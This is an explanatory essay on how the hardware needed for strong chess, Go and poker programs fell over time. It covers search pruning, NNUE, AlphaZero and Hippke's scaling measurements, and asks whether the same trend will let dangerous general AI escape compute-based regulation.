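# Why the falling hardware needs of board-game AI may not predict those of general AI

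## The pattern in games and the argument drawn from it

Programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker first ran on supercomputers or large clusters. Later programs that were at least as strong ran on phones, laptops, single graphics cards and ordinary servers. This fall in the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance is called compute migration. Some people who work on AI expect it to happen with general AI too, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. They expect the same for the dangerous abilities that could come with general AI, such as designing a pathogen. If they are right, dangerous AI will eventually run on equipment that millions of people own. Whether games are a good guide depends on why game programs came to need less hardware, and on whether the same reasons apply to general systems.

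### The record in three games

Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2009 a phone could play at that level. *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* (Atwood, 2016) describes how the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament on a 528 MHz phone while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. One tournament is a small sample of a program's play, but free programs on current phones play far better than any human.

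In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its distributed version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, now plays better than top professionals on one consumer graphics card.

In poker, hardware needs fell in about two years. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a supercomputer in Pittsburgh when it beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player game with a basic strategy that had been computed in eight days on a single 64-core server.

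### What the figures measure

An Elo rating can define a fixed level of play in chess, which makes it possible to ask how small a computer can reach that level. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. A player with a 200-point lead should therefore score about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Kasparov's level was about 2850, and Pocket Fritz's tournament result corresponded to a rating of 2898.

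An AI system needs hardware for training and for inference. Training compute is the arithmetic that a developer's computers do once to produce a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic that a computer does each time someone uses the finished model or program. A neural network, the kind of program behind AlphaGo and today's language models, stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations to train and 2 × 10^11 per token to run. Users would have to put 30 trillion tokens through it before running it had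 taken as much arithmetic as training it.

Memory is a separate limit. At two bytes per parameter, that model needs 200 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts a superhuman chess network at under 50 million parameters, or at most 100 megabytes, which fits on almost any device.

Deep Blue used almost no training compute. People wrote and tuned its rules for judging positions, and nearly all its computation went into searching ahead during the match. The drop in the hardware needed to play chess at its level, from a supercomputer to a phone, is therefore a drop in inference compute, and it is weak evidence about how much compute it takes to create a capable system.

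A hardware overhang exists when existing hardware is sufficient for some capability and only better algorithms are missing. Chess had one in the 1990s, when desktop computers were fast enough to play at Kasparov's level but nobody yet knew how to write the program. In experiments published in 2020, the engine Stockfish 8 reached that level at the speed of a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

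### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from games to general AI runs as follows.

1. The hardware needed for a fixed level of play fell by orders of magnitude.
2. Better algorithms caused much of that fall.
3. General capabilities resemble games in whatever allowed this.
4. So general capabilities will also come to run on small hardware.

Few people would contest premise 1. Premise 2 is also well supported for chess. Atwood's PC evaluated 4.5 million positions a second on a standard benchmark in 2006, and 17.2 million about ten years later. Atwood estimated that even an eight-core machine of that later time evaluated positions about ten times more slowly than Deep Blue. Yet the programs on such machines played much better than Deep Blue, so the improvement must have come from which positions they examined and how well they judged them.

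More of the progress in Go came from chips. Atwood calls the graphics card an unsung hero of AlphaGo's win, and lists the price of a billion arithmetic operations per second as $42,000 in 1997 and 8 cents in 2015. The split between chips and algorithms matters because a cheaper chip speeds up any program that can use it, whereas a better way to search chess positions may help only with chess.

The dispute is mainly about premise 3, where "whatever allowed this" could mean several things. A game program can compute exactly what position follows any move, and it can score a finished game without a person's help. A position takes up very little memory, and the program needs only one skill and hardly any facts about the world. If these properties allowed hardware needs to fall, and general tasks lack them, then chess is a poor precedent. But the properties may have mattered less than decades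 of effort by good programmers. In that case the hardware needs of general AI should fall too, since it now attracts far more effort than chess ever did.

People who judge that a hard problem can't be solved with less than a certain amount of hardware have a mixed record, which is a reason to be wary of dismissing the argument quickly. In 2006 Atwood wrote that, given the size of chess, better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to bring meaningful gains from then on. Ten years later Atwood called that completely wrong.

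The conclusion does not specify how far hardware needs will fall or how soon. The experimenter behind the 2020 Stockfish measurements guessed that the gain from better algorithms on very slow machines would stay below a factor of a thousand. Even if a training run that now takes 100,000 AI chips improved by that full factor, it would still need 100 chips, too many for a household but not for a great many companies. A reduction of several orders of magnitude therefore does not show that a system will run on a laptop unless we know how much hardware it needs to begin with.

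### Cheap to run, cheap to create, and cheap at the frontier

"General AI will run on small hardware" can mean three things, and discussions often confuse them. The mildest is that after a system has been trained, the finished model, or a smaller one with the same abilities, can later run on modest equipment. The evidence from games supports this reading most directly. Byrnes also defends it in 2023, when he considers what hardware is needed to *run* a human-level system after a few years of work on its efficiency.

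A stronger claim is that training a system with an old capability eventually takes so little compute that a newcomer could do it from scratch. The research group Epoch AI describes this kind of change in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which defines software progress as reducing the training compute needed for the same level of capability through better algorithms or data. Pluribus is some evidence for the claim within games, since one server produced its strategy.

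Even "cheap to create" is ambiguous, as Tarleton noted in an online exchange about whether a single PC could ever be enough for dangerous AI. A PC might be enough only after other people have run expensive experiments to find the right method, or it might be enough without them. The first possibility is easier to believe. In that case, limits on large computers could still prevent dangerous AI on a PC if they took effect before the experiments.

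Another claim is that the *best current* capability becomes cheap, which neither of the other two implies. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs let more groups reproduce what already exists, but also help the largest investors advance the frontier and keep their lead. The paper behind their post, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), separates an access effect (more actors can reach a given level) from a performance effect (each actor can reach a higher level). If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, a university may be able to afford last year's best model, while the biggest company puts ten times as much effective compute into its next one.

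In chess, the strength of the human champion is nearly fixed, and each doubling of hardware improves a top engine less than the one before. An engine on a phone and an engine on a server both beat every human, so the server's extra strength seems unimportant and is easy to overlook. General ability may not have a ceiling so close to human level.

Byrnes is not convinced that only an AI's relative strength matters. On that view, if a gaming PC can run a human-level system, a huge cluster can run a far stronger one, and its responsible owners can keep the careless in check. But whether an AI can manufacture a pandemic depends on its absolute ability, and the owners of stronger systems may fail to use them for defence. Byrnes compares this to gain-of-function research, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which capable people and institutions have so far failed to ban. If that is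 right, even the mildest conclusion is serious, because an old capability that needs little hardware to run could be enough for a catastrophe. The argument is strongest for harms where a single success is enough, and weaker where defenders with better systems can find and fix the weakness first.

### Who draws the inference, and how strongly

The 2020 Stockfish experimenter tentatively extended the chess result to AI in general, expecting future algorithms to get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware. The experimenter proposed similar measurements for voice and image recognition to check whether the result was universal, but also gave two reasons for doubt. No algorithm, however good, will drive a car on an Atari, and if general AI turns out to depend on special chips with a lot of memory, the large stock of older computers will be no use to it.

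Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew on games in a similar way in 2018, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. People once thought that chess drew on all of human intelligence, but a computation much smaller than an insect's brain plays it better than any human. Byrnes roughly checked this comparison and found that the chess network has under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought science clearly makes better use of human brains than chess does, but he was unsure how much better. Given the chess result, he found it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow but designed for science would badly outcompete humans at it, though he did not forecast this.

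Stronger claims mostly rest on other grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has said that human ingenuity might eventually get general AI running on a 1995 home computer, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes could find no written justification for this. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues more generally that the hardware needed for general AI must be falling every year, because knowledge of how to build it only increases. This is premise 2 without the evidence from games. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument doesn't establish how fast the hardware requirement falls, since nobody has a graph of how much hardware each level of knowledge would require.

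Byrnes bases his own case on the brain, which he thinks does no more than about 10^14 useful operations a second. From this, the 2023 essay gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 is enough to run a human-level system at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was about three thousand times higher, at 3 × 10^17 operations a second for a human-parity system five years after its first demonstration, although Byrnes notes that the Metaculus test set a lower bar for the system's abilities.

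In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) goes further and guesses that one consumer gaming GPU will be enough even for training from scratch, once somebody discovers a new kind of learning algorithm that works more like the human cortex. This assumes that language models are the wrong route to superintelligence, but Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

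A less specific version of the same expectation appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* predicts that the period in which AI takes enormous computing power to build will not last, because people could study existing language models to learn how intelligence works, and these insights could lead to more efficient algorithms.

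So chess and Go are a precedent that makes the most confident recent predictions of dangerous AI that needs little compute easier to believe, but those predictions do not depend on games. If premise 3 fails, the precedent no longer applies, but a critic would still have to answer the arguments from the brain and from growing knowledge.

### What depends on it

Controls on large computers work only while dangerous systems need large computers. They look workable at present because few companies make the chips and data centres are hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, concludes that states could probably monitor every relevant site as long as a cutting-edge training run takes more than 100,000 chips. But Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, warns that continued algorithmic progress may limit how well such controls work. The book's website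 suggests eight of Nvidia's H100 chips as a possible limit on what a person may own unmonitored, and a 100,000-chip training run would have to shrink 12,500-fold to fit within that limit. According to *Why a research ban?*, if consumer hardware ever became enough to train powerful AI, preventive measures would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. The site therefore also calls for a ban on research into more efficient algorithms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends a lighter proposal, Plan A, which mainly regulates specialised AI chips that differ greatly from those in phones and laptops. That distinction protects ordinary users only while dangerous training needs the specialised chips. Byrnes (2025) thinks it eventually won't, and that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence, so knowing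 the location of every giant data centre would be only marginally helpful.

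## How chess and Go programs came to need so little hardware

Chess programmers used faster chips, but they also found ways to examine far fewer positions and to judge each one better. In Go, looking ahead worked poorly until neural networks could guide it. Many of these methods depend on particular features of the games.

### Examining fewer positions

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming each side picks what is best for itself. If a typical position has *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, there are about *b*^*d* positions to score. In chess *b* is about 35, so looking six moves ahead means scoring 35^6 positions, or about 1.84 billion.

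Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip most of the search and still choose the same move. Suppose the program is playing White and has found that its first candidate move leads to a level game. It turns to a second candidate and finds that the first Black reply it tries wins White's queen. The program can drop the second candidate without checking Black's other replies, because they could only make that move worse for White, and White already has a better one.

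How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, it considers every option for one side but only one good answer for the other, so the number of options alternates between 35 and 1. The total falls to about 2*b*^(*d*/2). For six moves ahead, that is 85,749 positions, about 21,000 times fewer than in the full search. At 20,000 positions a second, roughly the speed of the phone program that won a tournament in 2009, the full search would take 25 hours and the reduced one about four seconds.

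Alpha-beta saves nothing when moves are searched in the worst possible order, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first. *CE-Games Chess Engine*, a technical profile of a program that one developer built in February 2026 for a Texas Instruments graphing calculator, gives a typical order. The program first tries the best move from any earlier search of the same position, then captures, then quiet moves that worked well in neighbouring lines.

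Selective search saves more, but it can make mistakes. The calculator program uses several such shortcuts. In one, it has the side to move pass, then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would never have allowed the original position, the program stops searching it. The program also searches quiet moves late in its list one move less deeply than the others. Near the end of a line, it skips moves when the side to move is several pawns short of what it needs. But it follows captures further than other moves, to avoid counting pieces in the middle of an exchange.

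These shortcuts rely on regularities of chess. Passing is nearly always worse than moving, so a side that could pass without getting into trouble must be doing well. The exceptions are mostly endings with few pieces, where having to move can lose the game. The calculator program therefore turns this shortcut off when a side has only pawns left.

Programs also avoid doing the same work twice. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so a program keeps a table of positions it has already searched, with their scores and best moves. On the calculator, this table has 4,096 eight-byte entries and takes up more than half of the 62 kilobytes of memory the program uses. A larger table used to make a big difference. In a forum discussion that Pope (2024) opened as *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, one participant quotes figures for two chess computers of the late 1980s.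 The one with a 128-kilobyte table was 20 to 60% faster in the middle game than the one with a 16-kilobyte table, and three to six times faster in endings with only kings and pawns. The method works only where exactly the same state keeps recurring.

### Judging each position cheaply

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the rules for scoring positions, such as points for a rook, a bonus if it stands on an open file, and a penalty for doubled pawns. A large neural network judges positions better but takes much longer. Goucher's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the past decade, examined about 100 million positions a second with hand-written rules. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a deep network, examined 40,000 a second.

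In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, a compromise taken from shogi (Japanese chess). Nearly all of its 10.5 million parameters are in the first layer, and the design lets the program avoid most of that layer's arithmetic. The input is a list of 41,024 yes-or-no entries, each of the form "my king is on this square and an enemy knight is on that one". Each entry has its own column of 256 numbers. The first layer's output, before a simple clipping step, is a constant plus the sum of the columns whose entries are "yes". There is one such column for each piece on the board other than the kings. The program keeps two of these sums, one for each king.

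After each move, the program updates the old sum instead of computing a new one. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the column for the old square and adds the column for the new one. If the knight captures a piece, the program also subtracts that piece's column. Computing the sum from scratch would take up to 30 column additions, and an ordinary matrix multiplication, which includes all the zeros, would take 41,024. Only a king move requires computing a sum from scratch, because every entry in that king's list depends on the king's square.

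The two sums then go through three small layers with about 17,500 parameters in total, which the program does recompute every time. After an ordinary move, the whole network therefore needs only about as much arithmetic as a conventional network with 20,000 parameters, although it stores 500 times as many and takes up about 21 megabytes.

Adding a neural network halved Stockfish's speed to 50 million positions a second, yet the program played much better. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo over 60,000 very fast games on one processor thread, and 89 Elo over 40,000 slower games on eight threads. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so these gains account for the lower speed. The program still needed no graphics card. The release notes for Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, describe it as a CPU-only engine.

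Some of the computation moved into training. Stockfish's developers had the older program search millions of positions, then trained the network to predict the results without searching. Goucher notes that producing these examples takes orders of magnitude more computation than training on them, because each one requires thousands of evaluations. A phone running Stockfish today benefits from that work without repeating it. NNUE is therefore good evidence that a finished system can come to run on little hardware, but much weaker evidence that creating one will come to require little computation.

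The network can be far smaller still if people choose its inputs well. *Sable*, by shubhxho, describes a complete evaluation network of 30,512 bytes for a hobby chess program. An early version, whose only input was which piece stood on which square, played 165 Elo worse than the hand-written rules it replaced. Making its middle layer up to eight times wider barely improved its fit to the training scores. The developer then added 166 inputs for features that chess players know are important, such as how many moves each piece has, whether a pawn has a clear path and how well pawns shelter the king. With these inputs, the network played 35 Elo better than the hand-written rules, though the margin of error was 34.

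### Guiding the search in Go

For decades, these methods worked poorly for Go. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview about rebuilding the program with modern tools, Eric Jang explains that the board has 361 points and a game between programs can last 300 moves, so a naive tree of possible games has about 361^300 branches. It is also hard to tell who is ahead until late in the game. Before AlphaGo, programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results, but most of those games contained moves that no competent player would consider.

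AlphaGo's neural networks proposed moves and judged positions. It had separate networks for the two jobs, which its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined into one. The program builds its tree of possible games gradually. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result so far of the lines that begin with this move, and *P* is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. *N* is the number of times the program has visited the position, *n* is the number of those visits that followed this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *c* is 1, that results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that the program has visited a position 100 times. An untried move with *P* = 0.2 gets a bonus of 2, which is higher than any possible average result, so the program will soon try it. An untried move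 with *P* = 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the program will ignore it as long as some other move is doing reasonably well. The program therefore never tries most of the 361 points.

The network also shortens the search by estimating the chance of winning from a given position. The program can therefore stop after some moves, whereas older programs had to play on to the end. Strong human players make a similar judgement when they agree that a game is over long before the board is full.

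KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, greatly reduced the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch, by a factor of 40 in Jang's estimate. AlphaGo Zero trained the part of its network that judges positions only on who won each game. KataGo's network also learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each point on the board at the end, so it learns from each game which areas went well or badly. When KataGo plays training games against itself, it makes most moves after a short search. It saves long searches for a minority of positions, from which it learns what to play. This produces more finished games for the same compute.

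A program needs exact scoring to learn who owns each point. Human players finish a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. Programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final board without having to decide which stones are dead.

Jang isn't certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the factor of 40 doesn't compare two programs at exactly the same level. But the cost has clearly fallen. Jang says that a project that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute, partly because language models can write the code. Go is therefore better evidence than chess for the stronger claim that systems become cheap to create.

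### How much search a given level needs

Hippke, an independent researcher, ran the 2020 experiment with Stockfish 8, then repeated it with better data and explained the method in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). An independent rating list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. At that chip's speed, this comes to about 17.5 million nodes (positions the program examines) per move. Hippke then matched the program against a copy with half as much time, matched that copy against one with half that copy's time, and so on. The matches had 100 games at first and 1,000 in the lower half of the range. Adding up the rating differences gives a rating for each amount of search.

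| Nodes per move | Reduction | Elo | Lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | none | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 2× | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 16× | 3205 | 35 |
| 68,300 | 256× | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,100 | 1,024× | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 4,096× | 1903 | 335 |

Stockfish 8 thus lost only 500 points when its search was cut to 1/256, which left it close to the best human players. The next 16-fold reduction lowered its rating by another 900 points, to the level of a good club player. The losses are uneven from step to step, and they may be overstated because matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

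Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, corresponds to searching roughly 85,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion in the three minutes or so it had for each move, several hundred thousand times as many for a similar level of play. This ratio is not a direct comparison of compute, because the two programs did different work at each position.

In 2020 Hippke used general speed ratings of old processors to estimate when home computers became fast enough to play chess at Kasparov's level, and arrived at a processor from 1994. The 2021 post instead uses measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old machines, which moves the date to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win. PC programs running on the hardware of their time reached that level in about 2006, so the hardware overhang was about ten years.

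These dates are approximate. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years, and one of the listed machines suggests an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 nodes a second. With 22.5 seconds a move, the average in the games behind the original rating, it would examine about 140,000 nodes, enough for a rating above 2950. Old machines also had less memory than Hippke's tests allowed for, though a programmer could probably have made Stockfish faster by adapting it to them.

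### Chips and algorithms

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) also ran the reverse comparison, with an old program on new hardware. Rebel 6, one of the leading programs of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure. Hippke then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, so better software contributed five doublings over those eight years. Faster chips contributed three, as a good home processor became about eight times faster.

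The split is similar when measured in rating points. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times as much compute. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list that covers many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones. Hippke therefore credits hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms with 50 to 70%. All the games in this test were fast, with 30 seconds or less on the clock.

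However, this doesn't quite measure compute migration. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that programmers design new programs for new computers. An old program may need an enormous machine to reach modern strength partly because nobody designed it for one. Some of the measured progress would then be adaptation to big computers, which doesn't help someone with a small one. To measure how far hardware needs have fallen, one should find how little compute a new program needs to reach the old program's level.

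Christiano later used Hippke's data to compare the gains from better algorithms and better chips since Fritz won the computer world championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have cut the compute cost of winning by a factor of about 50, and modern chips by a factor of much more than 1,000. At the level of 2015 programs, algorithms matter more than chips, because the old algorithms can hardly reach that level on any computer.

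This changes the case for premise 2, that better algorithms caused much of the fall in hardware needs. At the level of the mid-1990s, cheaper chips did more than better algorithms, although the algorithms' factor of 50 is still large. Algorithms look more important when the baseline is Deep Blue rather than Fritz, because Deep Blue's search was so wasteful. The difference matters for regulation because better algorithms could bring a system below limits defined by the amount of compute. Cheaper chips don't reduce the number of operations a system needs, so those limits would still apply to it.

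Hardware may have mattered even more in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo reaches 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on one processor core while examining a single line per move, and that older programs couldn't reach that rank on large clusters. Because the search methods are old, the commenter mainly credits new hardware, which made large neural networks practical to train. That seems to give hardware too much credit, since KataGo saved a lot of compute with better training methods on similar chips, though the early networks did need those chips.

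Another commenter objected that chess is a biased sample. People study it because it has a long and steady record, and fields with such records are those that improved through many small tricks. On other problems, a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and on still others nearly all the gains have come from hardware. Christiano replied to a similar doubt that returns to research may still be related across fields. If doubling the research effort brought similar gains in several areas, that would be some evidence about neural networks too. Testing this would require measurements from fields besides chess.

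### Where the savings run out

Hippke's table shows that a good algorithm helps little on a very slow machine. The point at which steep losses begin depends on the program. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, lost about 700 rating points when its search shrank 64-fold from about four million nodes per move, while Stockfish 8 lost about 470 over nearly the same range. Hippke suspects that nobody tunes chess programs for very small searches, because tournaments use fast computers and developers run their tests at millions of nodes per move. If so, some of the loss may come from this lack of tuning.

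The calculator program is a partial test of this idea, since its developer designed it for a very slow machine. At its highest setting, it examines about 10,000 positions in 27 seconds per move, or about 370 a second. The developer measured its strength at about 2083 Elo in games against weakened versions of Stockfish. With no special tuning, Stockfish 8 rates between 2238 and 2439 on Hippke's scale when it searches a similar number of positions. *CE-Games Chess Engine* also notes that the best commercial chess computers of the 1980s reached about 2000 to 2100 on processors of similar effective speed. The rating scales and thinking times differ, and one developer's 16-day project is hardly the best that anyone could do. Even so, almost forty years of progress in chess programming made strikingly little difference at this speed.

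Neural networks add a minimum memory requirement. In Hippke's 2020 experiment, Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the compute. That difference is modest, but some older machines couldn't run a larger network at all. In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke suggested that neural networks in general might have this limit, which would make old hardware less useful for them and reduce the overhang. NNUE has since made networks practical on ordinary processors, but its original 21-megabyte network is still about 80 times the size of the calculator's memory. Today's general systems are large neural networks, so the memory limit is more relevant to them than the results for Stockfish 8.

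Perfect play in chess endings still takes a lot of storage. An endgame table lists the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, which a computer finds by working backwards from finished games. The seven-piece tables that Hippke cites fill 140 terabytes, and more compact versions still fill many terabytes. The tables add about 50 Elo, while the first NNUE network added more than 80 and was over six million times smaller. A chess program can do without the tables because good estimates are usually enough to win. Programs may still need large stores of data for tasks that require exact answers to a huge number of separate questions.

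### How small a strong player can be

The developers of Stockfish 18 describe it as stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware. Other programmers compete to make the program itself as small as possible. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest for chess programs, has held side events for programs of at most 4,096 bytes, which is less than two printed pages of text. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports that the two best, Ice4 and 4ku, had ratings above 3000. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* reports that Ice4, by Mark Carlson, scored 43.5 points out of 48 in the fourth edition of the side event without losing a game, and reached a rating of 3041.

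The limit applies only to the program file. kz04px explains in *4ku* how that program fits into 3,820 bytes. The file contains compressed source code, which the computer unpacks and compiles at launch. Neither the compiler nor working memory counts towards the limit. *Ice4* (2023) describes a version for a regular TCEC event that ran 101 threads and used 96 gibibytes for its table of stored positions, 25 million times the program's size limit. The ratings above 3000 therefore show how little chess knowledge a strong program has to contain, but they are much weaker evidence of how small a computer it could run on.

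FIDE, the International Chess Federation, and Google also limited the hardware in a contest they held in 2024 and 2025. FIDE announced it as a test of programs that don't need powerful computers, with $50,000 in prizes and a deadline in February 2025. In the discussion that Pope started, chess programmers summarised the limits as one processor core, five megabytes of memory and 64 kilobytes for the program, which one of them took to mean compressed source code. They disagreed about whether these limits were strict. H. G. Muller, a veteran programmer, thought that only conventional alpha-beta programs with hand-written scoring rules could win. He also thought the limits were loose enough to admit the older version of Stockfish, which used such rules. A network the size of Sable's would fit too, so entrants had more choice than Muller's first comment suggests.

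The smallest programs have gaps that a beginner would notice. In the discussion *4ku 3.0* (2023), one participant describes a game from the final of an event for 4,096-byte programs. 4ku had a king, a queen and a rook against a lone king, but it gave away the rook, failed to force checkmate with the queen and drew under the fifty-move rule. It lost the match to Ice4 by 12.5 points to 11.5.

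## Exact simulators and what replaces them outside games

A chess program can fit into 4,096 bytes partly because the rules of chess are short. A programmer can use the rules to write a simulator, a program that gives the next state of a system for any state and action. A chess simulator takes a few hundred lines of code and can produce millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

During training, simulators supply game programs with as many practice games as the developer has the computing power to run, without human opponents. This reduces the resources needed to create a strong program. During play, simulators let a program work out what a move leads to instead of storing that knowledge, so the finished program can be smaller. A field with no good simulator could lose either benefit or both.

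### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, uses a simulator in both ways. It learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, starting from nothing but the rules. Its training repeats these steps:

1. As in AlphaGo Zero, a single neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Its parameters are random at first, so these outputs are useless.
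2. Before each move of a practice game, the program follows 800 lines of play through the simulator, using AlphaGo Zero's search method.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. It chooses moves for both sides in this way.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's preferences, and its estimate moves towards the actual result.
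6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For one position, training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each legal move *a*, *π*(*a*) is the share of the search that went to that move, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it. A further small term discourages very large parameters. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.05, but 400 of the 800 lines began with it. Training then pushes the 0.05 towards 0.5. The next search starts from this better guess, so more of it can go to later moves.

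The loop works because the network plus a search usually plays better than the network alone, so the search results are worth copying. Eric Jang contrasts this with copying the winner's moves. If two equally good programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because it found a single better move, a network trained to copy the winner would learn nothing new from thousands of the other moves. Search provides a useful target for every move.

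Learning this way takes an enormous number of simulated moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested an AlphaZero chess network with 27.6 million parameters that had learned from 44 million games. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, the training simulated about 3.5 trillion lines of play, or roughly 800 per move. A computer can simulate that many lines of chess, but no laboratory could run that many experiments.

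### Playing chess without looking ahead

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how well a program can play without searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of running Stockfish nonstop. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest.

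The largest network had 270 million parameters. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The paper gives possible reasons for the gap. Humans often resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more. The two ratings may also not be comparable, because most people on Lichess rarely play against programs.

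In a tournament among the programs, enlarging the transformer from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 rating points. AlphaZero gained 478 points by searching 400 lines per move instead of using only its estimates of the result, with no extra parameters. With search, it finished 171 points above the largest transformer, although its network was a tenth of the size (55 megabytes compared with 540, at two bytes per parameter). Stockfish relies on far more search, and its first neural network took up 21 megabytes.

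AlphaZero's search made much better use of computation than the transformer did. A rough count suggests that the two used similar amounts per turn, even though AlphaZero's network is smaller. The transformer processes 79 tokens for each move it scores, so with 30 legal moves it needs about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per turn. AlphaZero's network applies most of its parameters to each of the 64 squares, so evaluating 400 positions takes about 1.4 × 10^12.

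These figures do not establish how large a network must be to play well without search. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could approximate a search program, and did not try to build the strongest or smallest player. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, notes this difference in aims. One of Leela's networks scored 2418 without search in the same tournament, 119 points more than Ruoss's largest transformer.

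The experiment also removed the simulator only from play. Stockfish had searched ahead to produce all 15.3 billion training scores, and the finished program still consulted Stockfish in some overwhelmingly won positions. A developer could not have trained this network in a field where no program can produce billions of reliable scores. Losing lookahead made the chess program many times larger, but the trained network still needs only about half a gigabyte, which fits on a phone.

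### Games that lack some of Go's conveniences

In a 2017 post called *AlphaGo, in context*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the properties that made Go convenient for AlphaGo. The rules involve no chance, both players see everything, and the possible moves form a fixed list. A perfect simulator exists, games last only about 200 moves, and a program can score them quickly and clearly. There are also large records of human games to learn from. Karpathy pointed out that most real tasks lack several of these properties.

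Records of human games turned out to be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero studied none, yet won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Other games lack other items on the list, so comparing them can help show which items matter.

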